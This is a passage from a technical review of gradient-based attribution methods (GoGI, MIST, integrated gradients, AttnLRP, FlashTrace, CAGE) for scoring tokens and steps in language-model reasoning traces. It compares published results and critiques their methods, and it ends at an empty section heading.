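When the second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate, the estimate may be unreliable. In one model, flagging estimates where this ratio exceeded 0.3 caught 89% of those that were off by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The errors may also be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) traced 80% of the error in GPT-2 to four components. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to shortlist components and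 then patching those exactly. The same approach would suit steps in a trace, but none of these tests involved long reasoning.

### GoGI: pruning by gradient norm

Zhuang's Goal-Gradient Importance, or GoGI, is a plain gradient norm that Zhuang uses to shorten traces. It is the L1 norm of the gradient of the answer loss with respect to a token's state at one chosen layer:

$$G_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}}{\partial h_i^{(l)}} \right\rVert_1$$

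Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token $i$ after layer $l$. Zhuang looks for a middle or late layer where gradients are large, and used layer 23 of 34 for Gemma 3 4B. Other layers with large gradients gave similar results in preliminary tests, while layers with almost no gradient did worse.

Adaptive GoGI-Skip adds two rules to the score. It keeps more tokens in passages where the model is uncertain about its next token, and it limits how many tokens in a row it may delete, with a stricter limit in those passages. After training on the shortened traces, the Gemma model answered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 1.9 times as fast as the original, with an accuracy of 89.9% against 89.6%.

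Most of that success seems to come from the added rules. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 88.5% with the gradient score alone and a fixed deletion rate. It fell to 89.1% when the rules were kept but a general-purpose text-compression score replaced the gradient score. Across the four benchmarks, removing the rules lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, while replacing the gradient score lowered it by 0.3 to 0.8. These differences are small, but they give little reason to credit the gradient norm with the result.

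### MIST: necessity and sufficiency

In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) criticise GoGI because its norm does not follow from any explicit definition of importance. Their method, MIST, starts from two interventions and approximates both with gradients.

*Necessity* is the fall in the answer's log-probability when one token's residual state becomes zero while the rest of the trace stays in place:

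$$\phi_i = \log p(a \mid x, c) - \log p(a \mid x, c^{\,h_i \to 0})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $c$ the trace and $a$ the correct answer. *Sufficiency* is the gain when the model runs on the question alone and receives the token's state at its final position:

$$\psi_i = \log p(a \mid x, \text{patch}(i)) - \log p(a \mid x)$$

How much a token matters to a calculation can differ from how much it reveals about the answer. In "17 × 4 = 68", the 4 may be indispensable but reveal little on its own.

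Zhao's group measured both effects exactly on 100 traces from MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.07. The top 30% of tokens by necessity and the top 30% by sufficiency had an overlap of 0.28. If that figure is the share of one set found in the other, two random selections would overlap by 0.30. Both rankings were still informative. Keeping the most necessary tokens preserved the answer better than keeping random ones, and patching in the most sufficient tokens recovered more of the answer than patching in random tokens or vectors of matched length. Using a single importance score therefore involves an unstated choice between two nearly independent properties.

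The exact measurements need one run per token, so MIST replaces them with first-order estimates at each layer:

$$\hat\phi_i^{(l)} = \nabla_{h_i^{(l)}} \log p(a \mid x, c) \cdot h_i^{(l)}$$

$$\hat\psi_i^{(l)} = \nabla_{h_{\text{final}}^{(l)}} \log p(a \mid x) \cdot \left(h_i^{(l)} - h_{\text{final}}^{(l)}\right)$$

The necessity estimate is gradient times input for internal states, and the sufficiency estimate is attribution patching into the run without a trace. Each takes one forward and one backward pass. MIST then sums each estimate across layers, giving more weight to layers whose updates point towards the answer. It standardises both totals within the trace and combines them, with a weight of 0.6 on necessity. The layer weights are concentrated in the late layers, which is awkward for necessity because gradient times input vanishes at the outputs of the last two blocks in models that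 rescale their vectors, as all four tested models do.

The paper's appendices contain two direct tests of the linear estimates, both on GSM8K with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one, Zhao's group shrank a token's state at a single layer by varying amounts in eight traces. Among the states with the largest effects, the median fall in log-probability stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction. The estimates were therefore more accurate than one would expect from the saturation argument, but the median could be this close even if the estimate was far too small for many states.

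The other test compared the tokens selected by each estimate with those selected by its exact intervention:

| Estimate | Agreement on top 30% | Agreement on top 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Sufficiency | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Chance | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The estimates are useful for choosing tokens, although more than a quarter of the top 30% would differ under the exact measurement. GSM8K traces are short, and this study limited them to 512 tokens, so the agreement may not hold for traces of several thousand tokens.

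The main experiments compare models trained on traces shortened by each method. The baselines include GoGI's norm and the method in *TokenSkip* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025), which scores tokens with a separate, smaller language model. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to training on full traces, then the reduction in generated tokens, averaged over five settings that kept between 50% and 90% of the tokens.

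| Benchmark and model | MIST | GoGI norm | TokenSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | −2.4%, 21.3% shorter | −11.9%, 8.9% shorter | −4.3%, 20.0% shorter |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −1.3%, 13.4% shorter | −9.2%, 14.8% shorter | −2.1%, 10.4% shorter |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.3%, 9.3% shorter | −6.6%, 3.9% shorter | −4.1%, 10.2% shorter |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2%, 10.6% shorter | −3.8%, 7.2% shorter | −2.3%, 13.8% shorter |

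MIST kept more accuracy than the gradient norm in every row and shortened the output more in three of the four. The norm also did worse than TokenSkip in every row, even though TokenSkip doesn't use the model's own gradients. On two general reasoning benchmarks, MIST's lead over the norm was smaller, at 1.6 to 4.9 points.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GoGI because Zhao's group computed the norm at the second-to-last layer, not at a layer chosen by Zhuang's procedure, and left out the adaptive rules that produced most of the gains in Zhuang's own tests. MIST also differs from the norm in that it multiplies by the activation, combines many layers and adds sufficiency. A test of MIST's parts on MATH-500 with Llama-3.1-8B helps separate the effects of these differences. Necessity alone came within 3.4 percentage points of the full method at every setting, while sufficiency alone fell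 as much as 7.5 points behind when only half the tokens remained.

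## Scoring tokens with integrated gradients

Integrated gradients reduce the saturation problem by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs from a baseline, an uninformative input such as a row of padding vectors, to the real input.

### The formula and its check

Let $x$ be all the token vectors together and $x'$ the baseline. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move from one to the other in a straight line. The score of token $i$ is

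$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

With a zero baseline, this is gradient times input with an averaged gradient. In practice, a sum over $m$ steps replaces the integral, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x_i') \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m} (x - x')\big)$$

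The exact scores add up to the change in the target between baseline and input, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This holds because $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x_i') \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F$ as $\alpha$ grows, and integrating that rate from 0 to 1 gives the whole change. Gradient times input has no such guarantee. In the earlier example of a confident model, it scored one step at about 0.003, although removing that step lowered $F$ by 0.69. Integrated gradients give the step the full 0.69 if the baseline removes its contribution and nothing else.

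Completeness also provides a way to check whether there are enough steps. The scores should sum to the difference between $F(x)$ and $F(x')$, which takes two forward passes to compute. Sundararajan's group usually came within 5% with 20 to 300 steps, and they advise adding steps when the match is worse. For a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear, they used 100 to 1,000. The earlier function $1 - e^{-5x}$ changes by 0.993 between 0 and 1. Five steps give a total of 0.58, and 50 give 0.944, which is just within 5%. Taking each gradient at the middle of its interval instead of the end raises these totals to 0.953 and 0.993 without adding steps.

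Individual scores can be wrong even when their sum closely matches the true change in the model's output, because errors on different tokens can cancel. Using more steps may not make the ranking more useful. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) reports that increasing the steps from 50 to 250 for a sentiment classifier reduced the gap between the sum and the true change from 0.304 to 0.055. But masking the top-scoring fifth of the words lowered the predicted probability by 0.352 at 250 steps, only slightly more than the 0.345 at 50 steps.

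Fifty steps take about as much computation as 150 forward passes, or roughly as much as deleting each sentence in turn from one of the 144-sentence traces that Bogdan and colleagues collected. Memory is another obstacle. *ICE* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations, leaves integrated gradients out for models with seven billion parameters or more. Running the steps one after another keeps memory use close to that of a single backward pass, but even that can be a lot for a long trace.

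### Steps that need each other and steps that repeat each other

Let $a$ and $b$ indicate whether each of two steps in a trace is present (1) or absent (0). The target could be $F = ab$ if the answer needs both steps, or $F = a + b - ab$ if either is enough. In both cases, $F$ is 1 when both steps are present and 0 when both are absent.

| Target | Gradient times input | Effect of deleting one step | Integrated gradients |
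|---|---|---|---|
| $ab$ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |
| $a + b - ab$ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |

Along the straight path from zero, $a$ and $b$ both equal $\alpha$. The slope of $ab$ with respect to $a$ is $b$, which averages ½ over the path. The slope of $a + b - ab$ is $1 - b$, which also averages ½.

The second row shows the main advantage of integrated gradients for reasoning traces. When a model calculates something twice, the gradient and single deletions can give both calculations a score of zero, even though removing both would lose the answer. Such repetition seems to be common. Nikankin and colleagues altered single steps by deleting them, replacing them with filler, paraphrasing them, or replacing their internal activations with averages over other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes had a meaningful effect on whether the model reached the right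 answer. They attributed this to redundancy in the traces.

However, integrated gradients give the same scores in both rows. Someone shortening a trace could safely delete one of the steps in the second case but not in the first, and the scores don't show which case applies. Sundararajan et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

Comparing a step's score with the effect of deleting it can separate the two cases. For a target of the form $F = c_1 a + c_2 b + c_3 ab$, deleting $a$ lowers $F$ by $c_1 + c_3$, while integrated gradients give $a$ a score of $c_1 + \frac{1}{2}c_3$. A deletion effect larger than the score therefore suggests that the step works together with another one, and a smaller effect suggests duplication. Real models are much more complicated than this formula, but the comparison takes only one more forward pass per step, provided deletion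 and the baseline remove the step in the same way.

The even split comes from the choice of path. For $ab$, if $a$ rose to 1 before $b$ started to move, $b$ would get the whole score. Any path on which each coordinate moves in only one direction also satisfies completeness. Sundararajan's group prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they give other sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

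The axioms still leave room for judgement about how to assign credit. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign the whole change in output to $x_1$. Averaging over the two orders in which the inputs could be changed from zero to their actual values gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

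### Baselines for a long trace

Sundararajan's group recommend the zero vector for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zero length represents a word with no importance. But in models that rescale each vector to a standard length, the first block receives nearly the same input for $\alpha x_i$ as for $x_i$ until $\alpha$ is small. Part of the change in the target may then occur in a short interval near the baseline, where evenly spaced steps capture little of it. The completeness check should reveal the resulting error.

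Padding vectors are the usual alternative, and Wang and colleagues use them for reasoning traces. But padding isn't necessarily neutral, because, as Enguehard points out, an untrained padding vector may lie close to some words and far from others. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) found that a model's output was 1.12 on a sequence of 100 padding tokens and 0.07 on 100 mask tokens. Mask tokens stand for missing words during the training of models such as BERT, and integrated gradients worked much better with them in Enguehard's tests. Most reasoning models have no mask token, and some pad with their end-of-text token, which has its own meaning.

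The mean token vector at least lies in the middle of the model's token vectors. Nikankin and colleagues average over all the tokens in the trace, so the baseline depends on the content it is meant to erase. For example, the mean of a trace full of digits is skewed towards digits. Averaging over the whole vocabulary avoids this dependence. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, also lists random unrelated text as a baseline, which uses real tokens but introduces content of its own.

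The advice to pick a baseline where the target is near zero suits a target that is a probability, because the scores then add up to roughly the output. The advice needs care with log-probabilities. A log-probability near zero means near certainty, so the real input usually gives a value near zero and the baseline gives one far below it.

Another choice is whether the baseline blanks the question as well as the trace. Suppose the answer's log-probability is −0.001 with the full input, −2 with the trace blanked, and −12 with both blanked. If the baseline blanks both, the scores divide a rise of about 12 between the question and the trace. If it blanks only the trace, the scores divide a rise of about 2 among the trace tokens, and every question token scores exactly zero because $x_i - x_i' = 0$, regardless of its importance.

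Whether the question is held fixed or interpolated along with the trace also affects steps that repeat the question. A sentence such as "We need 17 × 24" duplicates information in the prompt, so it should share the credit with the prompt when both are interpolated and get little when the question is fixed. Holding the question fixed seems better for finding out what the trace adds to it. Interpolating both makes sense for comparing the two, but the question is then partly erased at the intermediate points. In either case, chat markers and any answer tokens before the one being predicted should stay unchanged. Sundararajan's group likewise kept the start and end markers in their translation example.

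### Points that correspond to no text

The point halfway between the vector for 68 and a padding vector generally doesn't correspond to any token. The straight path also moves all the tokens together, so they are all halfway at the same time. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it processes text. Completeness still holds, because it depends only on calculus. The scores can therefore add up to exactly the right total even when their division among tokens reflects the model's odd behaviour on the path.

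*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) bends the path towards real words. At each step, the algorithm chooses the next point from the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary, then adjusts any coordinate of the chosen word's vector that would move the wrong way. On one sentiment classifier, this reduced the average distance between the path and the nearest real word from 0.344 to about 0.23. The method did better than the straight path and other gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

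These paths can be jagged, and with few points the sum becomes inaccurate. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured median completeness errors of 30% to 110% for Sanyal and Ren's method. Their own version spaces points evenly along the straight line and picks a real word near each one, which lowered the errors to between 15% and 31%. Both ranges are well above the 5% that Sundararajan's group aim for.

Enguehard instead attributes the problem to fading all the words at once, which may change the sentence's meaning. Enguehard's method therefore fades one word at a time and leaves the others intact. It did better than the straight path in most tests. With mask tokens as the baseline, the straight path also did better than Sanyal and Ren's method, which casts doubt on how much the distance from real words matters.

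But moving one word at a time no longer gives redundant words credit. Completeness now applies to each word separately, so a word's score before normalisation is the target with the word in place minus the target with the word masked. Two forward passes give the same number without gradients. In the toy cases above, the scores would be 1 and 1 for $ab$, and 0 and 0 for $a + b - ab$, as with single deletion. Such scores unsurprisingly do well in tests that mask words.

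*DeltaTrace* uses no intermediate points, because its slopes span the whole change between a run on the real prompt and a run with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by the end-of-text token. When two factors of a product both change, each receives half of their interaction, so the scores in both toy cases are again ½ and ½. Sundararajan's group objected to earlier methods of this type because they can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. The objection seems to apply to *DeltaTrace* too, since how it divides the change depends on the rule chosen for each operation.

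Most of these tests used small classifiers on short texts. *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning* (Datta, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to generative models, scoring the worked examples in a prompt. It reports that the scores reliably captured the influence of individual examples, that later examples generally scored higher, in agreement with methods that don't use gradients, and that the prompt's format affected how well the method worked. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. In its experiments, a simple attribution method worked best, and larger models were generally harder to interpret with gradient-based methods. Neither paper's results carry over directly to reasoning traces, because worked examples in a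 prompt don't normally build on one another as the steps of a calculation do.

### Scoring the segments of long traces

The most detailed application of integrated gradients to reasoning traces is a study by Wang, Liu and Ren, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They scored every token with a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a padding baseline and 50 steps. The traces came from LIMO, a set of 817 selected mathematics problems. Scoring one set of traces took about seven GPU-hours, or half a minute per trace.

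They then compute two numbers for each segment. *Attribution strength* is their length-normalised sum of absolute token scores, rescaled so that the strengths in a trace add up to 1. *Direction consistency* measures how far the tokens of a segment $S$ pull the same way:

$$\mathrm{Consistency}(S) = \frac{\left|\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i\right|}{\sum_{i \in S} \left|\mathrm{IG}_i\right|}$$

A segment with scores of +0.4, +0.1, +0.3 and +0.2 has a consistency of 1. One with scores of +0.5 and −0.4 has a consistency of about 0.11.

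The selection rule ranks the segments by strength and takes the strongest until they hold 70% of the total strength. It then drops those with a consistency above 0.8. Wang's group regard uniformly positive segments as superficial elaboration, often of an answer already found, and uniformly negative ones as badly wrong turns. They think mixed signs indicate reflection. This is hard to confirm from the scores alone, because noise can also produce low consistency. If 100 scores of equal size had random signs, their consistency would average about 0.08.

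In both the shortest correct and the shortest incorrect of 32 responses per problem, 30 to 40% of the segments hold 80% of the strength. Wang's group take this as evidence that much of a trace is redundant. But strength favours long segments, so some concentration would appear even if every token scored alike. The segments they select are longer than average, making up about 33% of segments but 45% of tokens. The other segments did look less useful. A language model judged 49% of them to be cut off before finishing their thought, compared with 26% of the selected ones, and they repeated earlier text more often.

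As a more direct check, Wang's group measured the change in answer confidence. They added the segments to the prompt one at a time, sampled 32 answers from the model after each addition, and counted how many were correct. Segments with high strength and moderate consistency raised the fraction of correct answers significantly more than the others did, which is good evidence that the scores reflect something real. However, the group chose the 70% threshold to maximise this difference, so the gap at that threshold is partly a result of tuning.

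In the training experiments, the model reads the whole trace but learns only from the tokens in the selected segments. The table compares this with learning from every token, using accuracy averaged over six benchmarks. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most probable token.

| Model | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Length of greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.8% → 46.9% | 50.9% → 51.7% | 18% shorter |
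| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.1% → 64.5% | 65.5% → 65.8% | 12% shorter |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% → 45.6% | 43.4% → 45.0% | 5% shorter |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.4% → 33.8% | 33.0% → 33.5% | 8% shorter |

All the changes are improvements, but they are modest, and the greedy figures depend partly on very small benchmarks. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 26.7% to 40.0%. Those four extra correct answers add 2.2 points to the six-benchmark average, more than its total gain of 2.1. On another small benchmark, AMC23, the same model fell from 70% to 60%. Sampling averages over many attempts per problem, so the smaller gains in the sampling column are probably more reliable.

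On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on randomly chosen segments gave 45.1% accuracy with greedy output and 50.8% with sampling. Selecting segments by strength alone gave 46.9% and 51.4%. Adding the consistency rule left greedy accuracy unchanged and raised sampled accuracy by 0.3 points. Its clearest benefit was to shorten greedy output by a further 8%. When Wang's group deleted the unselected segments instead of merely not training on them, accuracy fell to 43.9% and 49.2%, below the results of training on full traces, so low-scoring segments are not necessarily safe to remove.

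These results don't show that the integral was worth the extra computation, because the rival selection methods included perplexity and entropy but not simpler gradient scores. Nikankin and colleagues compared gradient scores on their own traces. They used each score to choose which reasoning steps to delete, then measured the share of steps left when no more could be deleted without losing the answer, so a lower figure is better. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share was 27.8% with gradient norms, 29.2% with gradient times input and 26.1% with integrated gradients. They kept gradient norms because they take far less computation. However, they approximated the integral with only five steps, which may understate what integrated gradients can do.

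### Indirect influence

Wang's group write that they chose integrated gradients because the method captures both direct and indirect influence, but elsewhere in the paper they describe the scores as measuring direct influence. The claim is partly right.

Like any gradient score, integrated gradients count influence that passes through the internal vectors at later positions. They also improve on masking one segment at a time, because the path fades the later text too. While that text is partly faded, an early calculation can matter even if the text repeats its result, just as each step in $a + b - ab$ receives ½.

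The scores still come from a fixed trace, so they omit the influence a segment has by changing what the model writes next. Suppose $b$ in $a + b - ab$ is a later step that restates the result of $a$. If the model wrote $b$ only because $a$ was there, neither step would exist without $a$, and the true effect of $a$ is 1. If the model would have written $b$ anyway, the effect is 0. The finished text and the function $F$ are the same in both cases, so integrated gradients give $a$ a score of ½ in both.

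Checking answer confidence can't settle the matter. Wang's group object that adding segments one at a time underestimates those that contribute indirectly, such as by interpreting the problem or exploring a wrong alternative. A segment with purely indirect influence would fail that check. The training results offer weak support at best. Segments chosen for their immediate gain in confidence gave 44.7% with greedy output, against 46.9% for integrated gradients, and Wang's group attribute the lower score to neglecting indirect contributions. But random segments also did better than the confidence-gain method, which selected only 24% of segments on average, so its poor result may have another cause.

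Nikankin and colleagues trace indirect influence explicitly, using their gradient scores between pairs of steps. They start from the last step they keep and add the earlier steps that influence it strongly enough. They then repeat the search from each added step, so they can find steps that have little direct influence on the last one.

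## Following importance back through the reasoning to the question

When a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning tokens near the answer tend to receive most of the score, which leaves little for the question. This tendency, known as absorption, makes it hard to tell which words in the question led to the answer.

### How much the question loses

*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated absorption on Qwen-3 8B with a variable-tracking task. The prompt scatters assignments such as X1 = 12345 and X2 = X1 through irrelevant text, and the model has to follow the chain. The model answered the same prompt correctly both immediately and after reasoning. The prompt's share of the total score was about 19% for the immediate answer and 7% for the reasoned one.

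They also measured the *recovery rate*, which is the fraction of the known evidence tokens that appear among the top-scoring 10% of prompt tokens:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{|S_{\text{top}} \cap S_{\text{evidence}}|}{|S_{\text{evidence}}|}$$

Recovery of the evidence fell from 26% to 9%. A random ranking would recover 10% on average, so after reasoning the scores were no better than chance. The prompt's smaller share can't explain this by itself, because the ranking leaves out generated tokens. The order of the tokens within the prompt must have changed too.

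These figures come from a single example, and the paper is inconsistent about which scoring method produced the recovery figures. The group's main tests used 100 examples for each of four versions of the task. In those tests, a backward-pass method called AttnLRP recovered 17 to 23% of the evidence, while masking one sentence at a time recovered 1 to 6%.

### Whether absorption is an error

In the earlier trace for 17 × 24, the model can copy 408 from the last step, so it would probably still answer 408 if we blanked out the question and kept the trace. A low score for the question therefore correctly estimates the effect of removing it from a fixed trace. The score is misleading as a measure of the question's overall importance, because the model would not have written this trace without the question.

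The question loses its share of the score because a backward pass treats the embedding of every trace token as given. Once the model has written 68 in step 2, the number is available from that token, so the question receives score only for information that isn't already in the written tokens.

Pan and colleagues treat absorption as a failure because someone explaining a proof usually wants to find the original constraints, not the line just before the result. That is a reasonable aim, but these scores measure something else.

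The maps may also have recovered little of the evidence because they correctly ranked instructions about the answer's format above it. Those instructions still affect the answer directly, whereas the trace has already restated the evidence. Results in *DeltaTrace* support this explanation. It tested AttnLRP on the same task but ranked only the tokens of the passage, leaving out the rest of the prompt. With the same 10% budget, AttnLRP recovered 83% and 71% of the evidence on two versions of the task, compared with 21% and 23% in the original tests, so the original scores had apparently ranked tokens within the passage quite well.

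### AttnLRP

AttnLRP is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which is a backward pass with changed rules. A gradient measures how fast a logit would change, while relevance propagation divides up the logit's actual value. It starts with the logit of the predicted token and shares it out among the inputs of each operation in turn. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, set out the rules:

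- In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. If an output of 6 is the sum of 2 and 4 and has a relevance of 3, the inputs receive 1 and 2.
- An activation function passes its relevance to its input unchanged.
- A product, such as an attention weight times a value vector, gives half to each factor.
- The softmax function uses gradient times input.
- Normalisation layers treat their scaling factor as a constant.

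Arras and colleagues show that a modified version of gradient times input gives the same scores, which makes the method fast and fairly simple to implement. The modifications correct two faults of the ordinary version. For a product $ab$, ordinary gradient times input gives each factor the full value $ab$, so it counts the product twice. For an activation function $g(z)$, it uses the slope $g'(z)$, which can be close to zero. The relevance rule in effect uses $g(z)/z$, the slope of the line from the origin to the point $(z, g(z))$.

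Older versions of LRP for transformers also treated the attention weights as constants, so they gave no credit to whatever made the model attend to a token. AttnLRP does, but its softmax rule and the model's bias terms keep the scores from adding up exactly to the logit. AttnLRP still doesn't prevent absorption, because it treats the embeddings of the reasoning tokens as separate inputs.

### Recursive attribution

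A natural remedy is to ask where the important reasoning tokens got their information. Recursive attribution does this in repeated rounds, or hops:

1. Score all earlier tokens with the answer as the target, and scale the scores to add up to 1.
2. Set aside the scores of the question tokens.
3. Use the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights, and make the weighted combination of those tokens the new target.
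4. Score all earlier tokens for this new target, and scale the result by the share that the reasoning held.
5. Repeat from step 2, then add up everything that reached the question.

If $w_Q^{(k)}$ is the question's part of the scores in hop $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the reasoning's share in that hop, the total after $K$ hops is

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_Q^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \rho_j\right) w_Q^{(k)}$$

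Here are invented scores for the trace of 17 × 24. Each row shows how one target divides its score among the earlier text.

| Target | "17" | "24" | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Step 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | |
| Step 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | | |
| Step 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | |

At first, the question has 0.07 and the reasoning has 0.93. In the next hop, "17" gains

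$$0.08 \times 0.50 + 0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.10$$

and "24" gains the same amount, so the question's total rises to 0.27. The other 0.73 now lies on steps 1 and 2. Another hop brings the question to 0.93, and one more brings it to 1. A single hop therefore leaves most of the score in the reasoning, because the answer depends on step 3, which in turn depends on the two steps before it.

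Gradients can do the same with one backward pass per hop. The new target is the weighted sum $\sum_j w_j \log P(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ over the reasoning tokens $t_j$. Because of saturation, the 408 in step 3 might contribute almost nothing to the gradient, however large its weight, while an uncertain choice between "So" and "Thus" contributes a lot. Scoring each token or step separately and rescaling its scores avoids this, but requires one backward pass per token or step.

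Pan and colleagues built a fast version called FlashTrace. It doesn't use gradients. It uses attention contributions, meaning the vectors that attention copies from one position to another, and a measure of vector proximity. If $y$ is the vector at the target position and $z$ is the part that came from a given token, the proximity is

$$\text{Prox}(z, y) = \max\big(0,\; \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1\big)$$

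For $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, the score is $4 - 2 = 2$. For $z = (-1, 0)$ it is 0, because removing that contribution would make $y$ longer. FlashTrace adds up these scores over the layers. The totals measure how much of the model's internal state at the target came from each token, but not whether the token made the answer more or less probable.

FlashTrace is fast because, in attention, a source token contributes the same vector to every target position, scaled by that position's attention weight. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights over all the target positions first and multiply the vector once, so its running time barely depends on how many tokens the target contains.

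### Deletion tests and their results

To compare such methods, researchers mask the prompt tokens in order of score and observe how quickly the model's probability for its original response falls. The response, including the reasoning, stays fixed. Let $f_k$ be that probability after $k$ of $K$ masking steps, rescaled to run from 1 for the full prompt to 0 for the fully masked one. Let $s_k$ be the share of the total score on tokens that are still unmasked. Two common measures are

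$$\text{RISE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k, \qquad \text{MAS} = \text{RISE} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| f_k - s_k \right|$$

Lower values are better for both RISE and MAS. RISE depends only on the ranking, while MAS also penalises scores whose sizes don't match the measured drops. Published versions differ. *DeltaTrace*, for example, rescales the MAS curve before taking the area under it. The formula in the FlashTrace paper uses the share already masked instead of $s_k$, which would penalise a well-matched map.

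With one recursive hop, FlashTrace recovered 51 to 76% of the evidence on variable tracking, while no other method exceeded 25.3% on any version of the task. Its advantage in deletion tests was much smaller. On MATH, its RISE was 0.348, against 0.354 for Information Flow Routes (IFR), an older method based on the same proximity measure. On MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, FlashTrace's RISE was 0.128 and IFR's was 0.146.

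Recursion seems to account for very little of that gain. With zero, one and three recursive hops on MoreHopQA, FlashTrace's RISE was 0.127, 0.128 and 0.133, and its MAS was 0.209, 0.205 and 0.209. These figures don't support Pan and colleagues' claim that the first hop significantly improves faithfulness. The hops moved score from the reasoning to the prompt, which held most of it after three hops, but they apparently did little to change which prompt tokens ranked highest.

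The gain in speed is much clearer. For a target of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds on a machine with five data-centre GPUs, while IFR took more than 38 minutes. Integrated gradients took over 10 hours at that length and ran out of memory on most of the long-context examples.

Integrated gradients can take much less computation than that figure suggests. Pan and colleagues explained each generated token separately. With 20 points on the path, 5,000 targets would need 100,000 backward passes. Adding up the log-probabilities first gives a single target, which needs only 20 passes. Separate calculations are necessary only if you want a map for every token.

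### Attribution graphs over sentences

CAGE, a method by Walker and Ewetz, follows every chain of influence to its end. It works on sentences and can use almost any scoring method, including integrated gradients. For each generated sentence, it scores all earlier sentences, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The results form a matrix $A$ like the table above, with one row per sentence and rows of zeros for the prompt. The total influence along all paths is

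$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward through the text. For the invented scores above, CAGE would give 0.505 to "17" and 0.495 to "24".

Because of the rescaling, the prompt's scores for any generated sentence always add up to 1, so they cannot show how much the sentence depended on the prompt. If a model produced a memorised answer without using the question, CAGE would still divide a total score of 1 among the question's sentences. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that the discarded negative scores can represent real inhibitory effects, but found that keeping them made the results substantially worse, since they can grow or cancel as they pass through the graph. They also present the linear chaining of influence as a simplification, not a description of the model's computation.

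One test of CAGE used short arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in. It measured attribution coverage, the fraction of relevant sentences whose share of the score is between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. Compared with scoring the output directly from the prompt, CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, by 40% on average. In deletion tests, CAGE did better in all 80 reported comparisons, with average improvements of 11% on two datasets and 16% on the arithmetic problems.

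The coverage gains came mainly from methods that mask or replace text. For sentence masking, coverage rose from between 0.19 and 0.26 to between 0.42 and 0.44. For integrated gradients, CAGE made little difference on three of the four models:

| Model | Integrated gradients alone | With CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 |
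| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 |

One possible reason is that integrated gradients are less affected by absorption, because they split credit between the question and the reasoning that repeats it, while masking one sentence at a time does not. But this doesn't explain the very low coverage on Llama 3 8B, where even masking alone did better.

### Scoring only the question

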